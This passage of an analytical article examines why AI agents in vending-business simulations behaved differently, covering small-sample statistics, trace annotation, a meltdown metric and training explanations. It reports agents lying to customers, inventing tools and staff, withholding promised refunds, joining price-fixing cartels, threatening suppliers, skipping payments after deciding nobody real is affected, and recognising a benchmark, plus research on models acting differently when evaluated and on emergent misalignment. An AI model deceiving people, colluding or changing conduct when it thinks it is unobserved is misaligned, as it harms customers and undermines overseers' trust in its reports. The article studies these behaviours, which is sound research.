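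The objection explains why misconduct is common, but not why it differs so much between models. Every model receives the same instructions, yet GPT-5.5 refunded all its customers and Opus 4.7 refunded none, even though both had the same financial reason to refuse. The models may differ in how literally they take the word "solely", and in whether they assume that ordinary rules of business still apply when the instructions don't mention them.

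Andon Labs has varied the instructions for some models to see how much the wording affects their behavior. The founders described the results in the interview but gave no figures and did not name the models.

| Instruction | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| Be very aggressive and put profit first | The agent is aggressive |
| Less aggressive wording, in several degrees | Misconduct becomes less common |
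| Money doesn't count, only ethical conduct | No such misconduct |
| This is a simulation and affects nobody | More misconduct than before |

The ethics version shows that the agents can run the business without lying or colluding. It is weaker evidence of what they would do in practice, because it replaces the profit target instead of limiting it. A company would more likely tell an agent to make money but forbid it to deceive customers or coordinate prices. TechRepublic reports that in the Manager Coercion Benchmark, which tests how AI agents manage other AI agents, an explicit instruction not to coerce reduced the worst escalation in every model tested. But in AccountingBench, models that at first followed a stronger warning eventually ignored it, so a ban might also become less effective over a simulated year.

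In response to the objection, Petersson said that many people will give agents aggressive instructions, and that he isn't convinced a model should do harmful things just because someone tells it to. He compared the problem to killing a character in *Grand Theft Auto*, which worries few people because players can tell the game from real life. He would not want to bet that models can always make that distinction.

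The last instruction in the table tells an agent that its actions affect nobody. If that increases misconduct, an agent that reaches the same conclusion by itself may behave worse too. In one run, Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". Backlund added that developers train models in many simulations that are presented as real. A model could therefore learn to doubt that its setting is real and carry its simulation habits into a real business.

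Suspicion can also make an agent timid. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item from November, relays Andon Labs' account of Claude Fable 5.2, which ranked twelfth. The agent recognized the benchmark and recalled details of the benchmark's customer formula from the research paper. It suspected a trap when a supplier closed, took customer complaints for exam questions, and wondered whether its trading partners were fake.

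Fable 5.2's suspicions were partly correct, because the benchmark's public description mentions dishonest suppliers, closures and refund demands. But knowing this didn't make it a better trader. It negotiated weakly and placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and it earned less than models that bought in bulk, even though it had read about the formula that determines its sales.

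## How much a few runs can show about a model's style

The labels from 2025 aren't based on counts, whereas comparisons of the newer models at least count something, such as cartels per game or refunds per customer. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times, printed excerpts that illustrate failures well, and called Claude 3.5 Haiku's the "clearest and also most worrisome". Their paper documents escalation in two of ten Claude runs, despair in two of at most 20 Gemini runs, and missing tool calls in one of 15 OpenAI runs. It doesn't count these behaviours in the remaining runs.

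### What five runs can rule out

An excerpt proves that a model can behave in a certain way. A claim about style also depends on how often the model does so, and five runs give little information about that frequency. If a model breaks down in a fraction p of its runs, the chance of seeing no breakdown in five is (1 − p)^5. This chance is still about 5% when p is 45%, so five runs without a breakdown rule out only rates above about 45% (a one-sided 95% bound). One breakdown in five runs is compatible with a rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 72%.

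Fisher's exact test compares two small groups. For two models with five runs each, it works like writing each run's result on a card, shuffling the ten cards and dealing five to each model. The p-value is the share of possible deals at least as lopsided as the real result. If only one run broke down, every deal is equally lopsided because one model must get that card, so p = 1. If four runs broke down, all from the same model, the four breakdowns can fall on the ten cards in 210 ways. Only 10 of these give all four to one model, so p = 10/210, or about 0.048.

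| Breakdowns, model A | Breakdowns, model B | p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1.0 |
| 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.44 |
| 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.17 |
| 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.048 |
| 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.008 |

Researchers usually want p below 0.05. When they compare two models with five runs each, they can reach that only if nearly all of one model's runs show the pattern and almost none of the other's do. The published excerpts don't show any early pattern that often in a single model.

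Suppose one model escalates in 20% of its runs and another in 5%. A five-run comparison would detect this difference about once in 200 attempts. Exactly one escalation in five runs is only twice as likely from the first model (41%) as from the second (20%). The usual formula for the number of runs needed per model is

n = [1.96·√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p̄ is their average. The constants allow a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding a real difference. For 20% and 5%, the formula gives 76 runs per model. Fisher's test is stricter, and the standard correction for it raises the number to 88.

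| True breakdown rates | Runs needed per model |
|---|---|
| 80% and 5% | 8 |
| 50% and 5% | 19 |
| 20% and 5% | 88 |
| 10% and 5% | 474 |

Pooling the runs by maker gives larger groups, but the apparent difference between Claude and the other models depends on how the runs are counted and classified. Two escalations in ten Claude runs and none in 35 others give p = 0.045. If Gemini 2.0 Pro's results come from one run instead of five, p rises to 0.055. If o3-mini's unquoted attempts to find help also grew harsher, p rises to 0.12, even with all 45 runs.

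The pooled test is also partly circular, because readers got the idea of a Claude pattern from these same runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a comparison of coding agents, warns that gaps chosen after seeing the data look larger than they are. In that study, the weaker of two agents came out ahead in 28% to 44% of possible three-run comparisons, and reliably finding the widest gaps would have taken about 20 to 66 runs each.

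Runs of one model can differ a lot even with the same setup. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 traces by running coding agents ten times on each of 500 tasks. Repeated runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and the small differences grew into different strategies. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on a single attempt. Given five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time. It is therefore unsurprising that one Claude 3.5 Sonnet run ended with messages to the FBI and another with permit applications.

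### How the striking runs were selected

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on AI scheming (covertly pursuing goals that people don't want) with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, but researchers had not worked out how often such combinations would occur by chance. When the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with his chimpanzee, Nim, he found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the right signs.

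Both problems apply to the vending traces. The reports give no rate for the striking behaviour, and some of the strangest text follows hundreds of identical reminders. Summerfield and colleagues recommend stating how often a behaviour occurred and under what circumstances, though they don't object to anecdotes as such.

The selection continued after publication. Axel Backlund told Latent Space that hardly anyone noticed Vending-Bench for a couple of months, until someone else's tweet about it went viral. When Andon Labs later searched with Claude Code, it was also looking for things worth tweeting. An agent that just moves on to the next day, over and over, is unlikely to attract attention at any of these stages.

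### What differed besides the model

The excerpts come from very different situations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote to the FBI with nearly all its money left, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave up with about half left, and Haiku made its last threats as its money ran out. A fair comparison would look at models in the same position.

Ability also affects how often a model can break down, because a good trader places more orders and so has more chances to restock too early, while a weak one may never get its first order right. Counting breakdowns per failed restocking would be fairer than counting them per run, because every model counted would have faced the same obstacle.

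A harness still influences how models behave when they all use the same one. One of the interview hosts pointed out that Cursor adapts its harness to each model, and that even a new version of the same model may need different prompting. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, was much less active under one MerchantBench harness than under the other.

The unlimited reminders may have had the largest effect. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026), a study of reliability on long tasks, allowed only three reminders before ending a run. Under that rule, o3-mini's worst run would have ended after a few announcements. Gemini 2.0 Flash would probably have stopped soon after it declared failure, so its pleas and recovery would be missing. Sonnet's email to the FBI would probably remain, but not the mock crime database. Haiku's published threats were all tool calls, so the rule would not have affected them.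 This one harness setting could therefore have removed much of the evidence for Gemini's despair while leaving most of the evidence for Claude's escalation.

Some models also look calmer because part of their output is hidden. The o3-mini excerpt leaves out the model's internal reasoning, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet had no separate reasoning stage, so all its output was visible. A comparison should therefore score only emails, notes, tool calls and visible replies, which are available for every model.

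### Whether many tokens make up for few runs

A host of the Latent Space interview objected that the differences between Claude and other models might be anecdotal, with a sample size of one. Lukas Petersson answered that this "depends on what you define as an N", since a run can contain hundreds of millions of tokens and the same behavior kept recurring. He was talking about lies and price-fixing, not the breakdowns of 2025.

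Repeated events do count as evidence, but events in one run aren't independent. The agent reads its own earlier messages, so one threat makes the next more likely. Haiku's emails to its supplier were many threats about a single grievance. Statisticians adjust for this with an effective sample size:

n_eff = km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here k is the number of runs, m is the number of events in each, and ρ measures how alike events in the same run are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Suppose researchers check 100 emails for price-fixing, ten from each of ten runs. The emails are equivalent to 100 independent observations if ρ = 0, about 18 if ρ = 0.5, and only ten if ρ = 1. If the agent settles on a policy early and sticks to it, more tokens from the same runs can't raise the number of independent observations much above ten.

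Khanal and colleagues found signs that errors cluster in this way. Mistral Nemo, a small model, solved 53.5% of short tasks. If errors were independent, it should have solved about 28.6% of medium-length ones, but it solved only 12.1%. They suggest that an agent with a wrong hypothesis tends to stick with it, although the longer tasks may also have been harder.

Petersson's reply holds when the behaviour recurs across separate runs and the difference is large. Claude Opus 5 took part in cartels in all six of its Arena games, and Opus 5.5 in none of its four. These ten games are enough to show that the results differ (Fisher's test, p = 0.005), but the two models faced different rivals, so the test can't show that the models caused the difference.

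### Classifying traces without knowing the model

Someone who has heard that Gemini's output sounds despairing is more likely to see despair in a Gemini trace. The people classifying the traces should therefore not see the model names. They might still recognise a model's maker from the wording, so the researchers should also ask them to guess the maker and check whether they do better than chance.

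Yes-or-no questions make annotation easier to repeat. For *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), a collection of agent tests, annotators answered 18 such questions about each trace and cited evidence for each answer. Agreement between two rounds of annotation was moderate, with a pooled kappa of 0.66. *AgentRx* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.89 for three annotators labelling 30 failed runs.

Agreement between annotators started much lower in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), at about 0.3 to 0.4, largely because some cases were borderline and annotators interpreted the detailed categories differently. The researchers later had a second annotator practise on separate examples, then label 150 failures and 50 ordinary steps without seeing anyone else's answers. Including ordinary steps made it possible to measure how often they were mislabelled as failures.

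*Sentry* (2026), which describes a system that helps agents recover from errors, has useful definitions for o3-mini's problems. It separates calls that the program can't execute from "progress failures", in which an agent makes plans but takes no useful action. Its two annotators reached kappas of 0.82 to 0.89 before discussing their answers, so their agreement didn't come from persuading each other.

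A language model could classify many more traces than people can, but its instructions need testing. In the Harbor-Index work, a model's agreement with the human labels was 0.48 with one wording of a single category and zero with another, under which the model never chose that category.

Counting tool calls works well for detecting stalling, and nobody has to read the transcripts. It can't detect escalation, because an agent that emails threats every day is still making tool calls.

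### The Meltdown Onset Point

Khanal and colleagues propose an automatic measure that ignores what an agent writes and looks only at which tools it calls. They call it the Meltdown Onset Point. For the last w calls, let pᵢ be the share that went to tool i. The entropy, a measure of disorder, is

H(t) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The onset point is the first step t at which H(t) > θ and H(t) − H(t − w) > δ, meaning that the recent calls are disordered, and more so than the calls just before them. The researchers used w = 5 and, after calibrating on 1,590 runs of short tasks, θ = 1.711 bits and δ = 0.

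Five calls can produce only a few entropy values, so the threshold has a simple meaning.

| Different tools in five calls | Entropy (bits) | Above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | No |
| 2 | 0.72 or 0.97 | No |
| 3 | 1.37 or 1.52 | No |
| 4 | 1.92 | Yes |
| 5 | 2.32 | Yes |

The measure therefore flags a meltdown when an agent's last five calls used at least four different tools, after a stretch with less variety.

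Khanal and colleagues applied it to ten open-weight models (models that anyone can download), none of them Claude, GPT or Gemini. The full study had 23,392 runs of at most 70 steps each, on 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing. The table gives the share of runs with a reported meltdown under the simpler of two harnesses. Task lengths are estimates of how long a human would need.

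| Model | Up to 5 min | 5–30 min | 30–120 min | Over 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 4% | 10% | 5% | 19% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 4% | 7% | 4% | 13% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0% | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 1% | 4% | 2% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral Nemo | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Small 3.2, Qwen3 30B, Qwen3 32B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2.5 "melted down" most often on the longest tasks, yet they also completed the largest share of the work on them. Khanal and colleagues call this a paradox and explain that strong models try ambitious strategies, which can spiral into calling the same tool repeatedly with small changes. But repeated calls to one tool lower the entropy used to detect meltdowns. A simpler explanation is that good agents switch between tools more often, and the measure counts some of this varied work as a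 meltdown.

The measure would work poorly in a vending machine simulation. A competent agent might read its email, check its storage, instruct the sub-agent, check its balance and skip to the next morning. The measure could count this as a meltdown because the agent used five different tools in five calls. It could also miss real breakdowns. An agent that alternates between angry emails and waiting never scores above 0.97 bits, and one that only waits scores zero. o3-mini's announcements contain no tool calls, so the measure can't be applied to them.

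*UltraHorizon* (2025) interprets entropy the opposite way, treating a fall as a sign that an agent has become locked into an early habit. *AlphaDiana* (2026) measured token entropy, which is how uncertain a model is about its next piece of text. With the same model, failed runs with long outputs had low entropy in one harness and high entropy in another, so any threshold would need recalibrating for each harness.

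A more direct measure for a vending business is the number of messages between a failed restocking and the agent's next useful action, such as placing an order or restocking successfully. It doesn't require judging tone. Runs that end before the agent recovers can still count, with the number of messages from the failure to the end of the run as a minimum recovery time.

### A study that could settle the comparison

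Soligo and colleagues have shown that models can be compared on equal terms, though their test did not involve running a business. They gave nine models from seven families the same puzzles and questions and repeatedly rejected the answers. A Claude model scored 4,000 responses per model for frustration from 0 to 10. When GPT-5-mini rescored 260 of them, 78% of its scores were within one point of the Claude model's.

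In the longest conversations, over 70% of runs by the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma, Google's open-weight model, scored 5 or more, compared with under 1% for every model outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large. The gap supports the Gemini label better than the vending runs do, although the scale measures wording, not whether an agent stops working.

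A vending study could start every model from the same point, just after a failed restocking. The researchers would prepare 90 different histories leading up to that point, written in equal numbers by models from each maker. Another model would then paraphrase the histories, as Soligo and colleagues did in a separate experiment, so that no maker's style stands out. Each model would continue each history once, for 200 messages. Ninety continuations per model are just enough to distinguish a rate of 20% from one of 5%. Using 90 histories once each is better than using nine histories ten times each, because continuations of the same history resemble each other.

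Claims about a maker require several of its models as well as many runs. If three Claude models all behaved differently from three Gemini models, a test across models would give only p = 0.1. With four models from each maker, it would give p = 0.029. The study would need at least four models each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with a similar range of trading ability in each group.

Every model would run under two versions of the harness, one with unlimited reminders and one that allows the agent to quit. Three readers would classify the visible text using questions fixed in advance, without knowing which model wrote it. A program would measure the time to recovery. Ordinary full-length runs would show how often each model reaches a failed restocking on its own.

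| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Makers differ in the same way under both harnesses | The models have different styles |
| Differences disappear when agents can quit | The reminders produced much of the drama |
| All models follow the tone of the history | Earlier text matters more than the maker |
| Models from one maker differ as much as makers do | The labels describe single models |

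Running twelve models on 90 histories in each of two harnesses would produce 2,160 continuations. At the original rate of about 25 million tokens per 2,000 messages, they would use roughly 5.4 billion tokens, nearly five times as many as the 45 runs on which the first labels were based.

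## Training and character as explanations of the differences

Even a large and fair comparison would show only that models differ, not why. The obvious place to look for a cause is training, which has two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of books, websites, code and conversations, which produces a base model. Post-training covers everything after that, including training the model to answer questions, use tools and behave like a particular kind of assistant.

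At least five features of training could explain why agents broke down as they did. Several could have contributed at once, but the explanations lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What training would have done | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Genres in human text | Taught the model how complaints and robot stories usually continue | The wording follows the situation, whoever made the model |
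| Emotional tone | Made some makers' models gloomier than others | Tone differs between makers even when every model fails equally |
| Helpfulness | Taught the model to please and serve a user | An agent in trouble looks for someone to help it or to agree with |
| Character | Gave the model stable traits, partly through documents about it | The same traits appear across tasks and versions |
| Competence | Left early models weak at tools and long tasks | Breakdowns become rarer in every maker's newer models |

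### Genres learned from human text

A model trained on many letters of complaint has learned that they tend to progress from describing the problem to setting a deadline and then to threatening legal action. Once Claude 3.5 Haiku's context window contained several of its own letters to a supplier, a harsher letter was a likely continuation. Haiku even signed its one-second notice with a human name, John Johnson.

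The models may also be following patterns from robot fiction. In the trace that Backlund and Petersson print, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote of being "forever trapped in this digital prison". When Claude 3.5 Sonnet could not charge its robot, its "last words" adapted the line from the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* with which the computer HAL refuses an order from the astronaut Dave.

*The Persona Selection Model*, by the Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), gives a general account of such borrowing. It argues that a model learns in pre-training to imitate many characters, including real people, fictional people and fictional AI systems. Post-training then picks out and refines one character, the Assistant, but the model still draws on the others when working out what the Assistant would say. The paper explains Claudius's claim to be wearing a blazer this way, along with a claim by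 OpenAI's o3 to have run code on its own MacBook Pro.

Marks and colleagues' clearest example of borrowing from fiction involves Claude Opus 4. They asked it what made it different from other assistants, but wrote the start of its reasoning themselves, ending with "my secret goal of". The model continued with making paperclips, a stock example in writing about AI takeover. They find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training rewarded this goal. Because the unfinished sentence forced the model to name some goal, the test shows where the content of its answer came from, not that Claude has secret goals.

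If genre explains the wording, the same model should write in different styles in different situations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, writing a criminal case about an unexplained charge, permit enquiries about a poor location, and a musical about a broken charger.

Developers train on much of the same public text, so the training data for all their models presumably includes both legal complaints and robot stories. The genres in that data can explain why a breakdown sounds like a lawsuit or a film script, but not why one developer's models would write lawsuits more often than another's, unless later training makes them favour certain genres.

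### Emotional tone set in post-training

The best controlled evidence on tone comes from the puzzle study by Soligo and colleagues, in which a user kept rejecting the model's answers. Many of the number puzzles had no solution, and the user rejected even correct answers to ordinary questions, such as the capital of France. A more capable model could not have avoided the rejections, so differences in ability can't easily explain differences in how the models responded.

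Frustration built up over the conversation. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, the mean score rose from 1.5 after the first turn to 5.5 after the eighth, out of a possible 10. The models also used different words in their most frustrated answers:

- Gemma wrote about itself, with words such as "struggling" and "myself".
- Gemini was less openly emotional but harshly self-critical, favouring "unacceptable" and "inexcusable".
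- Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced an occasional "ugh" or "argh" in otherwise calm analysis.
- GPT-5.2 remained almost entirely technical.

Two of the early labels from the vending simulations fit these results fairly well, since Gemini blamed itself and OpenAI's model showed little emotion. Claude Sonnet 4.5's calm answers don't fit the label of escalation, but the model had no supplier to accuse and no email tool in the puzzles, and it is several versions newer than the Claude models that threatened people. Its result doesn't explain why the older models escalated.

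#### Where in training the difference arises

To find which stage of training was responsible, Soligo and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions. Base models have not learned to hold a conversation, so instead of repeating the test, the researchers took 20 frustrated responses from Gemma, cut them off partway, had a Claude model paraphrase them, and let other models continue them.

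Some responses were cut off after only 20 tokens, before any emotion had appeared, and others at the first emotional phrase. Base and post-trained versions of Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo each wrote 50 continuations from each of these starting points. The frustration score covered only the new text.

The base models behaved much alike. On the number puzzles, none had a mean score above 1.5. On the ordinary questions, base OLMo scored 5 or more in 14% of continuations, compared with 8% for Gemma and 5% for Qwen. Gemma's base model was therefore not the most easily frustrated of the three.

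Post-training then widened the differences between the model families. From the neutral starting points, post-trained Gemma showed high frustration in 6% of continuations, up from 2% for its base model, while post-trained Qwen and OLMo showed it in none. In the other conditions, post-training also raised Gemma's frustration and lowered that of the other two.

The gap between 2% and 6% is fairly small, and the 500 continuations per model are not independent because they come from only ten neutral starting points. The figures for Qwen and OLMo moved in the opposite direction, which makes the finding more convincing than the Gemma figures alone would.

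#### A small fix

If post-training created the tendency, more post-training should be able to remove it. Soligo and colleagues first tried reassuring Gemma by telling it that it was naturally calm and that puzzles were sometimes tricky, and by adding an encouraging sentence to each rejection. In three-turn conversations, the mean score fell from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5% of responses still scored 5 or more. No model outside Google's two families reached that rate even without reassurance.

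They then trained Gemma on 650 calm responses, mixed with ordinary examples. This failed to reduce frustration, and one variant slightly increased it.

What worked was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question. In each of 280 pairs, one answer was calm and the other frustrated. In its standard form, the method minimizes

L = −log σ(β[log(π(c | x)/π₀(c | x)) − log(π(f | x)/π₀(f | x))])

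Here x is the conversation so far, c is the calm answer and f is the frustrated one. π is the probability of an answer under the model in training, and π₀ is its probability under the original model. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how close the model in training stays to the original. The loss L falls as the calm answer becomes more likely relative to the frustrated one. Training on calm answers alone may have failed because it gave the model no frustrated answer to move away from.

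After one pass of training on the 280 pairs, the share of highly frustrated responses fell from 35% to 0.3%. All the pairs came from number puzzles, but the improvement carried over to ordinary questions, longer conversations and ruder users. Gemma's scores on tests of mathematics, science and reasoning did not drop. A developer can therefore greatly change a model's emotional tone without making it less capable.

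In a separate test, another model played a user who tried to provoke negative emotions through threats and dismissal. Before the fix, the Gemma models scored highest for fear, depression and frustration but not for anger. This pattern is closer to the despair in the Gemini vending runs than to Haiku's threats. The fix lowered Gemma's scores to about the level of Llama's and Qwen's, though OLMo and OpenAI's open-weight model still scored lower.

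The fix prevented spirals much better than it ended them. When the researchers had the calmer Gemma continue text that was already extremely distressed, 38% of its continuations still scored 5 or more, about the same share as for the base model. No model they tested recovered consistently from such a start. This also supports the genre explanation, because distressed text tends to lead to more distress whatever the model's usual tone. For a vending agent, a calmer first reaction might therefore matter more than any later attempt to calm it down.

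The link to Gemini is indirect. Google makes both families, and both scored high. But Soligo and colleagues could not study Gemini's base model or retrain it, because Google doesn't release Gemini's weights. They also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is newer than the two models that expressed despair in Vending-Bench.

#### How post-training changed Claude's tone

Anthropic researchers measured internal activity patterns linked to emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 before and after post-training, using the same prompts. Post-training strengthened low-energy negative patterns, such as "brooding", "gloomy" and "vulnerable". It weakened high-energy patterns, both positive ("playful", "exuberant") and negative ("spiteful", "obstinate").

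The replies also changed. The base model replied that it was flattered when a user called it the wisest AI they had ever met and basically perfect, while the finished model replied that such praise made it a bit uncomfortable. Asked about being retired, the base model wrote that it would accept the decision, and the finished model wrote that there was something "unsettling about obsolescence". Anthropic suggests that training may have steered the Assistant away from both flattery and defensive hostility.

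Such a shift would make Haiku-style threats less likely and sombre remarks more likely. It fits Sonnet 4.5's calm behavior in the puzzle study, but we can infer little from it about the Claude 3.5 models, because Anthropic reports no such measurement for them. The published examples are also conversations about feelings and existence, not business problems.

The labels on these patterns should be read with some caution. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeated part of Anthropic's method with static word vectors, which give each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. Averages of these vectors could also identify the emotion in a story, even when the story never named it. A pattern labelled "brooding" may therefore partly reflect words that often appear in text about brooding. Such word associations can't explain the shift itself, since the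 prompts were the same before and after, but they make it less certain what shifted.

### Training to be a helpful assistant

In its 2025 safety report, Andon Labs wrote that its agents had obviously been trained to be helpful chatbots and not to run a business. All of them were sycophantic, meaning they tried too hard to please. In one case, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 with the credit he had just bought.

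Claudius had similar trouble when it organised a vote on a name for its new manager. Lukas Petersson told Latent Space that one customer claimed to have the backing of Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, and of every Apple employee. Claudius credited that customer's suggestion with 164,000 votes. Another customer persuaded Claudius that the vote was for the job itself, won it, and was Claudius's chief executive until he resigned the next day.

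If models learn above all to serve a user, an agent in trouble should look for a user. Several early traces fit this explanation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet searched for a support team that didn't exist, and o3-mini tried to reach someone who could resolve its delivery problem. Gemini 2.0 Flash begged for something to do, but nobody in the simulation could give it a task, since the only message from its "user" was the automatic reminder.

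The same habit can produce false statements. An agent running on GPT-5 falsely told Andon Labs' staff that it had a tool for filling Amazon shopping carts, and invented a name and a list of inputs for it when they asked for details. An agent running on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, invented four members of a pricing team to reassure someone who feared that prices were unfair. Andon Labs found that in nearly all the deception it saw at that time, an agent made something up to please a customer.

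These examples come from several makers' models, as we would expect if they result from a kind of training that all the makers use. But helpfulness that comes from shared training does little to explain the differences between makers. It also fits badly with Haiku's threats, unless we assume that Haiku treated the supplier as an opponent of the business it was serving.

#### What models drift towards when they talk to themselves

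Petersson conjectures that agents left talking for hours drift back to being helpful assistants, which extends this explanation. Andon Labs had told Seymour Cash to put profit first, but when Claudius described a customer's difficult situation, Cash would agree to an exception. After more discussion, the two would hold the same view.

This explains the agreement in their overnight exchanges better than the talk of transcendence, which developers probably didn't train for. The religious tone might come from pre-training, if the increasingly grand messages began to resemble spiritual writing.

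A comparison between Claude models suggests that the drift depends on training. One of the Latent Space hosts recalled that when Anthropic let two copies of an early Claude 4 model talk to each other, they began writing in emojis and declaring that silence was golden. Claude Mythos Preview instead tended to say that it was done and ready to end the conversation. This account is second-hand, includes no figures, and covers only Anthropic's models.

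Andon Labs' radio stations are the closest thing to a comparison across makers, because each agent spent months reading its own broadcasts. Gemini drifted into business jargon and Grok into loops, while GPT stayed restrained. However, one station per maker is weak evidence. A cleaner test would pair two copies of each model, give every pair the same neutral opening and no task, and repeat this many times. Mixed pairs, such as Claude with Gemini, would show whether one model can shift another toward its own style.

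#### What reinforcement learning may have changed

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times, and training strengthens whatever led to a high score. Petersson said the first version of Claudius came before this method "really took off". (He remembered the model as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Anthropic identified it as 3.7.) Andon Labs wanted an entrepreneur that would stock an unusual item only if, say, five other people also wanted it, but Claudius ordered whatever people requested. Petersson said newer models trained with more reinforcement learning had changed in this respect.

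Axel Backlund said that with a recent Sonnet model, Claudius was better at avoiding prices that were too low, so it needed a strict manager less. He said the two agents had also divided the work sensibly, with Cash taking on new projects and Claudius handling daily requests.

Training on task scores gives a model less incentive to please everyone it deals with, which could make it a better trader but also a more ruthless one. Such a change would fit the contrast between the agents of 2025, which made things up to satisfy customers, and Opus 4.6, which promised a customer a refund and kept the money.

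One of the hosts suggested that something in Anthropic's reinforcement learning might explain why this behavior recurred in Claude models. The other replied that neither he nor the founders could know. OpenAI also uses reinforcement learning heavily, and in early 2026 its models seemed to behave much better than Claude in the same simulation, so the amount of reinforcement learning can't be the whole explanation. What the tasks rewarded, and whether they penalized dishonesty, may matter more.

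### Documents and training that define a character

Some developers also use character training, which tries to give models stable traits and values. Anthropic describes the character it wants for Claude in a public document it calls a constitution. If such a document shapes behavior, models trained on it should show the same traits in a shop, a simulated town or a coding session.

Marks and colleagues propose one way this could work. For any training example, they ask what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt. Training on the example should then make the Assistant more like that character, even in situations the example doesn't cover.

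They support this with several experiments by other researchers. In the best-known one, models trained to write insecure code in response to simple requests also began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. This makes sense if the training data looked like the work of a malicious programmer. When the researchers changed the prompts so that the user explicitly asked for insecure code, the models did not begin to express these desires. A programmer who writes insecure code on request, perhaps for a lesson, is not being malicious. The code was essentially the same in both versions, so the difference must come from what the prompts implied about the character writing it.

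Documents alone can have a similar effect. Researchers trained one model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant named Pangolin responds in German. They gave it no examples of Pangolin doing so, but when they told the model to answer as Pangolin, it wrote in German. Another team trained Llama Nemotron, an open-weight model, on documents that described it as adding type hints (notes about the kind of data a program expects) only when someone was evaluating it. Afterwards the model added them when it was told, or could work out, that it was being evaluated.

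If texts about an assistant can change how it behaves, as these results suggest, widely shared stories about Claude writing to the FBI or Gemini calling itself a disgrace might teach later models to act that way in vending runs. They might equally teach models to recognise the situation and avoid the mistake. However, the stories would make up a tiny part of the training text, whereas the experiments used many documents that repeated a single claim.

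The experiments show that training can give a model a character and that narrow examples can change its behavior broadly. But none of them compared makers or had an agent run a business, so they don't show that any maker's character training caused an agent to threaten, despair or wait. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behavior the Assistant character explains. They write that they know of nothing in Claude's post-training that would directly reward emotional language. If nothing did, Claude's outbursts were more likely a side effect than a trait Anthropic intended.

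### Plain competence at tools and long tasks

The simplest explanation for the early breakdowns is that the models of 2024 and early 2025 were poor at noticing and repairing their own mistakes. An agent that checks its storage a second time, for example, can correct its mistake before it gets to the point of deciding whether to email the FBI. As the models improved, they broke down less often, and whatever distinctive ways they had of breaking down no longer showed.

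Backlund and Petersson found that their weaker group of models failed more often than the stronger group, usually in similar ways. By 2026, models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI got through a full simulated year. Improved general capability fits this timeline better than any other explanation. The three companies presumably made different choices about character and tone, yet dramatic collapses became rarer for all of them during the same period.

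Poor tool use also explains much of o3-mini's worst run, in which the agent named the right tool but failed to call it. A model better trained in tool use would have advanced the simulation's clock, whatever its character.

But competence doesn't explain the differences in tone. In the puzzle study, every model had its answers rejected, but only Google's models wrote highly distressed responses. The fix for Gemma changed its tone without lowering its test scores. Competence seems to determine how often an agent gets into trouble, while other parts of training influence what it writes when it does.

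A model's calmness and its skill at recovering from errors may still be hard to separate in a business. Training on long tasks includes many errors and repairs, so a model could learn to respond calmly to failures as it learns to fix them. Calmness could also improve performance, if an agent that isn't writing about catastrophe is more likely to check its inbox. Researchers could test this by starting Soligo and colleagues' two versions of Gemma from the same failed restocking and counting how often each one restocks successfully. If the calmer version did better, tone would be part of the cause of breakdowns and not just a symptom.

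### Differences within one maker

Models from the same maker share more of their training than models from different makers, so comparing them can help to separate the explanations.

| Models | What they shared | What differed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku | Official language, rising stakes, similar use of tools | 1,560 units sold on average against 23; only Haiku threatened a named person |
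| Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gloom and a false belief that the business was failing | Practical worries against existential fiction; Flash recovered |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | Maker and a goal of earning money | Many lies, then none that Andon Labs found, then some again |

Haiku and Sonnet both relied heavily on the scratchpad and kept in close contact with the sub-agent that tended the machine. Sonnet turned these habits into sales, but Haiku almost never did. Their shared training may have given them the same working habits, and perhaps the same tendency to write formal notices, while the difference in ability determined how well each one performed. This formality did not always lead to threats, as Sonnet's calm search for permits shows.

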